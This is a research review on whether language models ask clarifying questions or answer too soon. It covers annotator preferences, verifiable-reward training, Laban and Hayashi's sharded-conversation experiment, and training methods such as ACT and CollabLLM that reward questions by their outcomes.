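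Annotators' preferences also depend on how they read the request. An annotator thinking of the 1947 film sees a correct answer, Edmund Gwenn, beside a question that seems unnecessary, while one thinking of the 1994 film sees a wrong answer and a sensible question. If 70% of annotators have the older film in mind and choose accordingly, the answer wins 70% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model scores it about 0.85 points above the question. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the higher score every time, even though 30% of annotators preferred the question. Majority voting has a similar effect. With three annotators per request, the answer wins the vote about 78% of the time.

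Annotators can easily miss an ambiguity if one reading occurs to them first. Natural Questions is a collection of real Google searches that several people answered independently. In its development set, they gave more than one distinct answer to about 42% of the questions, although some of the differences were only in formatting. Other annotators who later looked specifically for ambiguity found it in about 56% of the questions and collected 2.6 times as many answers to the ambiguous ones.

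The researchers present their explanation as speculation, and they used simulated users instead of studying annotators at work. The idea is at least consistent with the small Google study of health questions, in which eight of ten people preferred the chatbot that asked first. Those people had answered the questions and read the advice that followed, which annotators ranking the next reply cannot do. InstructGPT's labelers had even less chance to reward a question, because they skipped the most unclear requests. Zhang, Knox and Choi propose letting annotators answer the question and judge the reply that follows. Wu and colleagues' CollabLLM covers more of the conversation by simulating several future turns.

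### Does the habit carry over from complete problems?

Verifiable-reward training mostly uses complete problems, where questions should score low. If six of eight rollouts solve the complete snowball problem and two ask for facts already in the prompt, the solutions get an advantage of +0.58 and the questions get −1.73. The model could learn not to ask when it has everything it needs, or it could learn not to ask at all, and it can't learn the difference from complete problems alone.

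Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for 600 steps on a large collection of maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Before and after training, they tested the models in conversations that revealed school maths problems piece by piece, like Laban and Hayashi's. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, sorted the replies into answer attempts, questions, refusals and other types. After training, answer attempts made up a larger share of the replies, even though facts were missing.

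Yet the same models also solved more of the problems:

| Model | Competition maths before | Competition maths after | Piece-by-piece conversations before | Piece-by-piece conversations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 16.9% | 22.9% | 17.0% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.7% | 37.8% | 35.4% | 47.2% |

The researchers argue that ordinary verifiable-reward training makes models more likely to get lost in conversation, and they attribute the higher accuracy to better maths, which is plausible. In relative terms, the 7B model's accuracy rose by about a third in both the conversations and competition maths. The 1.5B model's rose by about 54% in the conversations and 36% in competition maths, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training harmed its conversations overall. The published results compare the conversations with much harder competition problems. A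 fairer comparison would use the same school problems in complete form, to measure how much accuracy each model loses when the facts arrive gradually.

This type of test also penalizes guessing only lightly, because a model that guesses on every turn still gets to answer once it has all the facts. Guessing would do more damage with a user who waits to be asked for details, or in a task where the first answer is final.

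Training also made the models' choices less varied. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible continuations, fell quickly to about 0.1. A model that has stopped producing questions during training can't be rewarded for them, even if the developer later changes the reward. Several modified versions of GRPO and related methods, designed to preserve variety, raised the 7B model's accuracy in the conversations from 47.2% to between 47.7% and 51.6%, so the loss of variety probably accounts for a small part of the difficulty.

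A second study, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025), looked at abstention and found a clearer decline. The researchers trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems, using PPO, an older algorithm, instead of GRPO. They then gave the models problems that have no answer, often because a necessary fact is missing, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On one set of maths word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did this 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 1% or less. The rate also fell on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, although the training contained only maths.

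In one of their examples, someone writes a run of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The start of the run isn't given, so many answers are possible. Instead of asking for it, the trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues' results are evidence that the habit carries over, even to a different subject. They do not show how often a model would have asked for the missing fact, because the researchers counted only an exact "I don't know" in the place reserved for the final answer. A reply that correctly explained what was missing but put anything else there counted as an answer. Some of the decline may therefore come from a narrower habit of always ending with a number, which training on solvable problems also rewards.

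### Are models unable to ask, or do they choose not to?

If training has only made questions less likely, a model should still be able to ask good ones when forced to. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *InteractComp* with 210 search questions. Each describes a little-known target using only features that it shares with something famous. One describes a team sport in which players hit a very fast projectile and opponents try to intercept it. The answer is hornussen, a Swiss sport played with a puck, but the description also fits baseball. The model can search the web, ask a simulated user a yes-or-no question, or give its final answer.

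GPT-5, the best of 17 models, answered correctly 13.7% of the time. This rose to 67.9% when the researchers supplied the missing details, so most of its errors came from not having them. Access to a search engine may have discouraged it from asking questions. With search removed and questions still allowed, GPT-5 reached 25.2%, and all eight models in this comparison did at least as well as they had with search.

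On a sample of 50 test questions, the researchers first raised GPT-5's step limit to 20. It still asked fewer than two questions on average and got 20% right. They then required it to ask a minimum number of questions before answering. Accuracy was still 20% when it asked about six questions on average, but reached 40% when it asked about nine. GPT-5 could find many of the missing facts by asking, but it seldom asked enough questions on its own. The gain is only ten more correct answers, so its exact size is uncertain.

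The other models gained less from being made to ask:

| Model | Best accuracy when free to choose | Best accuracy when forced to ask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 6% |

GPT-4o-mini already asked far more than the others, using 74% of its steps in the main test for questions, but it answered only 7% correctly. It had trouble choosing useful questions and using the replies. Deng and colleagues found a similar division in the failures of individual models. GPT-5 answered after asking little or nothing in 70.5% of its failures, while Claude Sonnet 4 searched and asked but still settled on the wrong target in 87.8% of its failures.

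The test makes guessing look worse than it usually is, because its designers chose a famous alternative that is always wrong and rewrote questions that models could answer without help. In ordinary use, the most likely reading is often correct.

Agents that operate a phone for someone lack more familiar kinds of information. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) gave seven recent models 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone, along with a history of 3,051 things its owner had done. The agent could work out some of the missing details from the history, but only the user knew the others. In one task, the user asks the agent to send a friend the user's share of the cost of last night's show. The agent has to ask which friend paid and how much to send.

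The agents had instructions to ask when a detail mattered and the history didn't settle it. On average, a task needed 0.89 details that only the user could supply, but the agents sent between 0.08 and 0.35 messages with questions per task. Claude Opus 5 obtained the most of these details, at 44%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash obtained 11%. When the agents did ask, nearly all their questions were specific and easy to answer. This rules out the simplest explanation, that models don't know how to phrase a question.

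The researchers also read the failed attempts of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Sometimes the agent noticed that a detail was missing and filled it in anyway. Qwen often considered asking in its reasoning before it guessed, as one would expect from a model whose training rewarded only answers. At other times the agent never noticed the gap. For example, when a user asked for a round trip without giving dates, an agent left the app's pre-filled dates in place. A reward for asking would not help directly here, because the agent has to notice that the dates are missing before it can ask about them. Agents sent 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable and the app made the problem obvious.

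In a further experiment, the agents had to look for gaps and ask about them before starting the task:

| Model and condition | Details obtained from the user | Requests that obtained a needed new detail | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, free to ask | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asks first | 85.0% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, free to ask | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |
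| Qwen3.8-27B, asks first | 69.0% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

The extra step more than tripled the share of details that both models obtained, so they were already able to ask for most of them but didn't. It also led to more unnecessary requests. More than half of what Claude Sonnet 5 asked for was irrelevant, repeated or already answered by the history, and both models were only partly able to tell which questions were worth asking. Single-turn training could contribute to both the missing questions and the unnecessary ones, since it gives a useful question and a pointless one the same score.

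Neither benchmark can establish that single-turn rewards caused the behaviour, because the researchers tested finished models without varying their training. Ning and colleagues suggest that optimising agents to complete tasks on their own also contributes. Without a user to answer questions during training, such an agent might avoid asking them even if its reward depended on the outcome of a long task.

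## What happens when a model answers before it has the facts?

A wrong early answer does little harm if the model drops it once the user supplies the missing facts. In the snowball problem, a model that gave 3 hours as its answer after the fourth message can still change it to 5 after the fifth. Laban and Hayashi's experiment of May 2025, the source of this problem, tested whether models can do this. On average, 15 models performed more than a third worse than they had on complete requests.

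### How a complete request becomes a conversation

Laban and Hayashi took requests from existing tests with known answers and had GPT-4o split each one into separate pieces of information, which they call shards, then reword each shard as something a user might type. The first shard states the overall aim, and the others have to make sense in any order. To check that nothing was lost, they ran three versions of each request ten times each: the original, the shards joined into one message, and the joined shards in shuffled order. They dropped any request on which either joined version scored below 80% of the original's score, and reviewed the rest by hand.

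This produced 600 requests for six tasks. Four of the tasks have answers that are either right or wrong: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools and school maths problems. The other two, table captions and cited summaries of about 20 documents, are scored from 0 to 100.

Each model received each request in three conditions. In the full condition it received the original request, in the concatenated condition it received all the shards as a list in one message, and in the sharded condition it received at most one shard per turn. The model was not told that information would arrive gradually. The experiment ran every combination of model, request and condition ten times, which took more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

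Averaging the published scores over the models gives this picture:

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calls to software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Cited summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Laban and Hayashi give three figures for the size of the drop. The first, 39%, is a relative loss. For each model, they divided the sharded score by the full score on every task and averaged the ratios, finding that models kept about 61% of their full score. Their introduction describes a fall of 25 points, from 90 to 65. The published scores fall by a similar amount but are much lower, with a plain average over all six tasks dropping from about 66 to 39. A figure caption gives 35% without a derivation. The 39% figure is the easiest to check and the best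 one to quote.

Average losses ranged from 34% to about 50% across all the models. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 lost about as much as small ones, and the two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better.

### Aptitude and unreliability

To find out whether models had become less able or more erratic, the researchers compared the ten runs of each model on each request. If $S$ is the set of ten scores, then

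$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude is roughly the score of a model's best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Aptitude was 16% lower on average in the sharded condition than in the full condition, and unreliability was 112% higher. In sharded conversations, a model's best and worst runs on the same request were about 50 points apart.

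Laban and Hayashi conclude that the loss is mostly in reliability. But on tasks with right or wrong answers, the two measures exaggerate this, because two correct runs out of ten are enough for an aptitude of 100. If a model's chance of success fell from 90% to 50% on every request, its aptitude would stay close to 100, while its unreliability would rise from about 30 to about 98 (with the usual interpolation between runs). The result still means that models can solve most of these requests in conversation some of the time, so they haven't lost the necessary skills.

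Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, didn't help much in sharded conversations. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete requests fell from 17.8 to 2.8, but in sharded conversations it stayed near 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. The remaining randomness can change a word in an early reply, which affects everything that follows.

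### Wording, length and the kind of task

Rewording can't explain most of the drop. The concatenated condition uses the shards' wording but delivers them in one message, and models scored 95.1% as high on it as on the original requests. The researchers had removed requests that rewording affected badly, which partly explains the high figure. But this selection also makes the comparison useful, because on the remaining requests the main difference between the concatenated and sharded conditions is the gradual delivery. Wording matters more for the three weakest models, which kept only 86% to 92% of their original scores.

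Models can become less reliable even in short conversations. The researchers split 31 of the requests into versions with two to eight shards and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on them. Both models became much less reliable with only two shards, and splitting the requests further made little additional difference.

Gradual delivery is harmless when the model can finish each part separately. In one test, the user asked for an English translation of a ten-sentence German document and supplied it two sentences at a time. GPT-4o scored 40.9 on a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 35.9 when it received the whole document at once. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting changes the whole answer to the snowball problem.

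### Four explanations

Laban and Hayashi looked for patterns in the conversations and proposed four causes. The best known is that models attempt a full answer too soon. For Python and maths, they grouped conversations by how far along the first answer attempt came:

| Position of the first answer attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
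| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

They could not do this for the other tasks, because models usually attempted an answer on the first turn.

They also think that models rely too heavily on their earlier attempts. Correct Python programs were 27% longer in sharded conversations than in the full condition (850 characters compared with 668). The extra code could be left over from assumptions that the user's later messages had made unnecessary.

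Another proposed cause is that models neglect the middle of the conversation. In summaries written on the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, and only 8% to documents from the second or from the third.

The last is reply length. The researchers sorted each model's runs on the same request by reply length, and the shortest fifth averaged 40.7 while the longest fifth averaged 35.6. Tool calls were the only task that did not follow this pattern. Longer replies have more room for invented details, which the model may later treat as facts from the user.

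### Do early answers cause the failures?

The timing scores don't establish this, because the models chose when to answer. A model may answer early on problems whose first messages make them look simple, and such problems may be harder to get right anyway. Early attempts would also look worse than they are if they were more common in sharded Python, where models did worse than in sharded maths. The pattern is also less uniform than the paper claims. Three of the 15 models scored lower when they first answered in the last fifth than in the fifth before it, and DeepSeek-R1 dropped by 16 points.

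Another difficulty is that conversations stop at the first correct answer. If the researchers measured the first attempt's position against the number of turns that took place, every conversation whose first attempt was correct automatically falls in the last fifth, which would score well even if timing had no effect. Measuring against the number of shards would avoid this problem. Their description, the share of "turns of the conversation", fits either method.

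The comparison also has a bias in favor of models that start answering early, because they get more attempts and need only one to be correct. They still did much worse, which is some evidence for the researchers' explanation.

Their experiments with repetition provide stronger evidence. In one version, each user message repeated everything the user had said so far. In another, the sharded conversation ran as usual and the user then restated all the facts in one final message. The scores below are averages for the four tasks with right or wrong answers:

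| Model | Sharded | Repetition on every turn | Final recap | Concatenated | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 90.9 | 93.0 |

For GPT-4o, repetition on every turn recovered 18% of the gap between the sharded and full conditions, and the final recap recovered 52%. The recap is less practical because nobody knows which message will be the last.

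GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the final recap than with the concatenated request, even though both contain the same facts. The difference is that the recap came after a conversation, so something in the earlier turns, other than the facts being spread out, lowered the score.

The most likely source of the lost accuracy is the model's own replies, and two later studies removed them. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, deleted the model's replies from sharded maths conversations and kept the user's messages, and accuracy partly recovered. In some of the failures they inspected, the model had invented a detail early on and kept it until the final answer.

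*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports the same effect in newer models. On 107 sharded database requests, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1% with its earlier replies in context and 69.2% without them. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 on requests chosen for their difficulty. They held the earlier conversation fixed and regenerated only the last reply. Removing the model's earlier replies raised accuracy by 8 to 18 points.

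They also tried to find out which parts of the replies lower accuracy. They took 111 passages from the models' replies in 30 conversations and generated the last reply many times with and without each passage. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average. But for 16 passages, removal moved accuracy up or down by at least 25 points, and chance alone would produce about nine such passages. A few bad statements therefore seem to account for much of the harm.

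Together these results show that a model's earlier replies cause some of its later failures. They don't show how much of the harm comes from premature answers, because deleting every reply also deletes questions and general discussion. A direct test would delay the model's first answer until a randomly chosen turn and compare final scores.

### Is it reasonable to guess?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) interpret the same behaviour more favourably in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. In their view, a model trained to be helpful acts sensibly when it assumes what a typical user would want and offers a provisional answer. The conversation fails later, when the model misreads the user's next message. If the user adds a fact without correcting a wrong assumption, the model may take this as approval.

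They divide the model's task into two parts:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\; P(I \mid C).$$

$C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ is a possible intention of the user, and $R$ is the reply. $P(R \mid I)$ describes how the model carries out a known intention, and $P(I \mid C)$ describes how it infers the intention from the conversation. Models score high on complete requests, which suggests that they can carry out a known intention, so Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to $P(I \mid C)$.

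Their remedy puts a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant:

1. For each task, the researchers take five requests that the assistant solved when complete but failed in conversation.
2. Another model compares each failed conversation with the complete request and writes a short list of rules for rewriting.
3. On every turn, the mediator reads the conversation and the rules, and writes one complete request in the user's voice.
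4. The assistant answers the rewritten request instead of the conversation.

No model needs further training. The researchers tested the method on the four tasks with right or wrong answers, using five runs per request:

| Model | Full | Sharded | With the mediator | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
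| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

The paper lists an average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2 on full requests, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. The method helped most with calls to software tools, where DeepSeek's score rose from 42.3 to 88.0. The researchers also tried putting the shards in a logical order instead of a random one, but GPT-4o-mini still lost 38% of its full score, so random order isn't the main problem.

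The mediator clearly works, but the theory behind it is less convincing. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap by themselves, because users leave out information that no model can recover from the conversation. That is true after the first snowball message, but by the last one the user has stated every fact. The mediator is also evidence against the argument, since it reconstructs most requests from the same conversation with only a few general rules. If one language model can do this when instructed, training could presumably teach another to do it unprompted.

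To support the claim about model size, they cite Laban and Hayashi's results as showing a constant loss of about 60% for models of every size. This appears to be a misreading, since about 60% is the share of performance that the models kept.

Liu and colleagues also say that the rules capture an individual user's habits. But the example rules they publish are for the mediator to collect the facts the user gave, ignore the model's replies and finish with the original question, which would be good advice for any user. The test also has no individual habits to learn, because the same kind of simulator plays every user.

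A simpler explanation for the improvement is that the assistant no longer sees its earlier replies. Summaries, which can carry mistakes forward, helped far less. GPT-4o-mini scored 54.7 with a summary of the conversation and 53.6 without one. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports a similar contrast for GPT-5.4-mini on database requests. With a faithful summary of the whole conversation, the model's accuracy was at most 53.3%, compared with 56.1% for the ordinary conversation. It reached 75.7% with a method that rebuilt the request from the user's messages alone and added only the parts of the model's work that had passed a check.

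The same researchers found that the rewriting model can pick up the assistant's mistakes. When it could see the assistant's replies while working out what the user wanted, accuracy on a small set of hard maths problems fell from 80% to 40%, below the 60% achieved with no rewriting. Telling it to rely only on the user's statements didn't close the gap. Liu and colleagues' mediator also reads the assistant's replies but still improved scores considerably, so it is unclear when an instruction to ignore them is enough.

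Hiding the replies can also remove information the model needs. In a simulated telephone helpline, where only the assistant's messages recorded the diagnostic tests, GPT-5.4 completed 68.4% of tasks with the full history and none without its own messages. Liu and colleagues did not test their mediator on tasks of this kind. Developers can avoid the problem by changing the model instead of its input, for example by training it to abstain until it has the facts or to rely less on its earlier reasoning.

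### What the test leaves out

Stopping at the first correct answer also rewards repeated guessing. A model that guesses on each of the four turns before the last, with a 10% chance of being right each time, has a 34% chance of succeeding before it has all the information. A real user couldn't tell a lucky guess from a wrong one, so the rule makes the sharded scores overstate how well the model would serve that user.

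The rule for the last turn puts cautious models at a disadvantage. Once the user has no shards left, the conversation ends after the model's next reply. A model that has all the facts but asks whether there is anything else to consider scores zero, unless it has already given a correct answer.

The 39% figure measures only how badly models recover after an incomplete start, not the harm a wrong early answer does if the user acts on it.

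The simulated users are also unusual because they supply every fact, never lose patience and never change their minds. Laban and Hayashi argue that real conversations are therefore likely to go worse. But a real user who reads "3 hours" may point out that the model ignored the melting, while the simulated user reveals the next shard. Only a study with people could show which difference matters more.

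Real chats also contain fewer conversations of this type. Huang and colleagues had a language model classify later messages in real chats, and it judged that 36.4% could be understood without the earlier conversation. In a separate sample of 150 conversations, another model found that 14% of GPT-5.2's new replies wrongly carried over material from earlier replies. That is common enough to matter, but the sharded test deliberately creates the problem in every conversation.

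### Do newer models still get lost?

The original experiment used models from 2025 and earlier. As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of all six tasks on a 2026 model, but there are partial reruns. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, lost 47% on four tasks, more than GPT-4o-mini lost in the same study.

Losses were smaller in 2026 tests under different conditions. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, sharded 750 factual questions that each require several linked facts, such as when the father of a particular prince died. They ran each question five times on ten models. Without access to documents, performance fell by 17% on average. It fell by 18% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the most accurate model, and by 7% for Gemma-4-31B, while the small Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better in conversation. When the models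 could retrieve documents, the average loss was 11.7%. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by 1.9 points.

These losses are well below 39%, but the scoring was lenient. Handa and Azad gave partial credit for overlapping words and counted the best answer in each conversation, so extra guesses could only help. The answers were also only a few words long, which leaves less room for mistaken assumptions to build up than in a program or a database query.

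GPT-5.4-mini's database results come closer to a rerun of the original experiment. It scored 63.6% with the shards joined in one message and 56.1% in conversation, a relative loss of 12%. In the original, GPT-4o-mini lost more than half its score on this task, falling from 90.7% to 40.2%. It is odd that the newer model scored so much lower on the joined requests. The two test set-ups probably differ, so the smaller loss may not mean that newer models recover better.

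## Does scoring the whole conversation teach a model to ask?

To reward a clarifying question for what it leads to, a developer has to continue the conversation, usually with a simulated user, and score the question by the result. Researchers have done this in several ways, and each made models better at getting missing information. There is much less evidence that the models learned to ask only when something was missing.

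### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed a simple version in 2024, which simulates one more exchange before deciding which reply is better:

1. Fine-tuned models write six candidate questions and one direct answer to a factual request.
2. The dataset lists the answers that are correct under different readings of the request. For each of them, a simulated user who expects that answer replies to every candidate question.
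3. A model answers the request again, now with the question and the user's reply in its prompt.
4. Each candidate gets a score, and the higher-scoring of two candidates becomes the preferred one. If a question ties with the direct answer, the direct answer wins.

The score of a candidate $m$ is the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they expected:

$$s(m) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i = y_i\big].$$

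Here $k$ is the number of simulated users, $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ expects, and $\hat y_i$ is the answer that user gets. For the question about who played Santa, "Edmund Gwenn" satisfies one of two users and scores 0.5, while "Which film do you mean?" scores 1 if the model knows both casts. If the model asks whether the user likes old films, it still has to guess which film they mean, so that question also scores 0.5 and loses the tie to the direct answer.

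The model then learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. If $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the other, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

which makes the preferred reply more likely than it was under the starting model $\pi_0$, and the other reply less likely.

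To test the labels, the researchers trained models that always ask one question. They ranked the same candidate questions either by two-turn scores or with an existing reward model that had learned from 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The table gives F1, a measure of overlap between the answers the users got and the correct ones:

| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
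| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, after further training on single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, after further training on two-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Single-turn labels improved Llama 2 but barely changed the other two models, while two-turn labels improved all three. The two-turn labels were also based on the known answers, which the reward model didn't have, so looking ahead may not account for the whole difference.

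The simulated users probably inflate the benefit of asking, because they knew the expected answer and could give hints. The researchers removed only replies that contained the answer itself. A real user who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer. On questions with only one correct answer, Llama 3's F1 rose from 31.2 when it answered directly to 42.9 when it asked first, almost as large a gain as on ambiguous questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this as a sign that asking can help even when a request is clear, but hints may explain some of the gain.

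The method also gives every reading the same weight. The answer "Edmund Gwenn" scores 0.5 whether half of users or 99% of them mean the 1947 film. The method uses the burden of a question only to break ties, so the labels favour asking even when one reading is almost certain.

### Contrasting questions with answers

Two-turn labels stop after one question. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACT, a method that continues for as long as the model keeps asking. It starts from conversations in which annotators have marked whether the assistant should ask or answer at each point. The assistant's original reply is the preferred one, and a large model writes a contrasting reply that does the opposite. In one example, a user asks for the recorded investment for the Americas, and the table lists both leases and loans. The preferred reply asks which the user means, and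 the contrasting reply gives the figure for leases.

During training, the model's own replies gradually replace these examples:

1. The model writes a reply, and a classifier decides whether it is a question or an answer.
2. If the model asked when it should have answered, or the reverse, its reply becomes the rejected one.
3. If it made the right choice, a simulated user responds to any question, and the conversation continues until the model gives an answer.
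4. If that answer is right, the whole exchange becomes the preferred reply. If it is wrong, the whole exchange becomes the rejected one.
5. DPO updates the model on the new pair.

In ACT, the annotators' labels determine whether the model should ask. The simulated conversation only tests whether the question was useful and whether the model could use the reply. Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on 50 conversations about financial tables, using a 7-billion-parameter model:

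| Training | Choice between asking and answering | Final answers | Answers given after a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| With the model's own replies, no simulated turns | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

The first column is macro F1, the average of one score for asking and one for answering, and the others measure overlap with the correct answers. Simulating later turns hardly changed the choice between asking and answering, but it raised the quality of the answers the model gave after asking a question by 7 points. Overall, though, the final answers were only 0.6 points better than after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

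ACT helped more on other tasks when data were scarce. After ACT training on 50 conversations about database queries, 43.6% of the final queries returned the right result, compared with 21.9% after supervised fine-tuning. With 250 conversations, the figures were 52.3% and 51.0%, and supervised fine-tuning on all 14,000 examples reached 63.1%. A language model can also supply the labels. On the financial conversations, its labels agreed with the annotators' 98.5% of the time and led to almost the same results.

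### Simulating the next two turns

CollabLLM, the method of Wu and colleagues, has no labels for when to ask. A question earns a high reward if the conversations that follow it go well. The researchers call this the multiturn-aware reward:

$$\text{MR}(m_j \mid h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{t_{j+1:K}}\big[\, R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t_{j+1:K} \mid g) \,\big].$$

This is the multi-turn score $Q(h_j, m_j)$, averaged over the later turns $t_{j+1:K}$, except that the scorer also receives the user's goal $g$. CollabLLM estimates it by simulating three continuations of at most two turns each, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and averaging their scores.

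For code and maths, the length penalty in $R^*$ is 0.0005 per token. A question and reply totalling 50 tokens add a penalty of 0.025, while a 600-token answer adds 0.3, so a short question is penalised much less than a long answer that misses the point. The penalty reaches its limit of 1 after 2,000 tokens, and the maths conversations in the tests averaged more than that, so it may not have distinguished well between long conversations and very long ones. For documents, the rate is 0.0001 per token.

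Looking only two turns ahead also favors asking for everything in one message. Suppose Jay's friend opens with the snowball problem and answers only what the model asks. If the model asks for the rate, the target and any losses together, it can solve the problem on the next turn. If it asks for them one at a time, the simulation ends before it answers, and the first question gets no credit for the solution.

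Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who needs a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies complete code but adds steps the user didn't request, such as removing common words. The other asks about the user's preferences. A language model that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness preferred the code. A check of the solution alone gave both replies zero, because the first contained wrong code and the second contained none. The multiturn-aware reward strongly favoured the question, which led to a correct program.

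The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in four ways. For the first two, GPT-4o played the assistant and generated several replies at each turn. The reply with the highest multiturn-aware reward continued the conversation, and 500 such conversations per task formed the training data. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the best replies, while offline DPO trained it on pairs of better and worse ones. For the other two, the model being trained wrote the replies. PPO started from the supervised model, and online DPO started from the offline DPO model.

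| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code (% passing tests) | Maths (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Untrained, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a target document. Wu and colleagues report an 18.5% improvement in task performance, which is the average relative gain of online DPO over the untrained model instructed to ask. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. On the 200 maths problems, 4 points is eight more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. However, all three tasks improved, and the conversations became shorter.

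The 46.3% improvement in interactivity is weaker evidence that the questions were useful, because the model's training reward included a language model's rating of engagement, and another language model judged a similar quality in the test.

The study with people supports the results better. Each of 201 participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and participants finished 10.4% sooner. They took longest with the assistant that was told to ask questions, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." CollabLLM also sometimes asked people to repeat information. Participants started with only a rough idea of what they wanted to write, so questions were unusually likely to help.

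### Recovering hidden details

M R and colleagues focused more closely on getting missing information. They hid between 1 and 15 details from each description of a photograph and had Qwen3-8B question a simulated user before writing its own description. In training, their reward for recovered details weighted all details equally, regardless of importance.

They trained one version with a patient user, who answered every question, and another with an impatient user, who could stop at any point. If the model may ask at most $B$ questions, the probability that the impatient user answers no more than $b$ of them is

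$$P(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}.$$

On average, this user answers about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers tested both versions on 78 new photographs. In fixed mode, the model had to ask one question for each hidden detail, unless the user stopped it. In open mode, it decided when to stop and could ask up to twice as many. The table gives the percentage of hidden details recovered, with the untrained model's scores for the impatient user calculated from the published gains:

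| Model | No questions | Patient user, fixed | Impatient user, fixed | Impatient user, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8 | 27.7 | about 28 | about 13 |
| Trained with patient user | 13.6 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 61.9 |
| Trained with impatient user | 18.2 | 76.4 | 65.9 | 57.7 |

Training improved recovery by 37.6 to 57.7 percentage points in every condition that allowed questions. It made little difference when the models couldn't ask questions, so they had learned to get details from the user and not just to guess them better.

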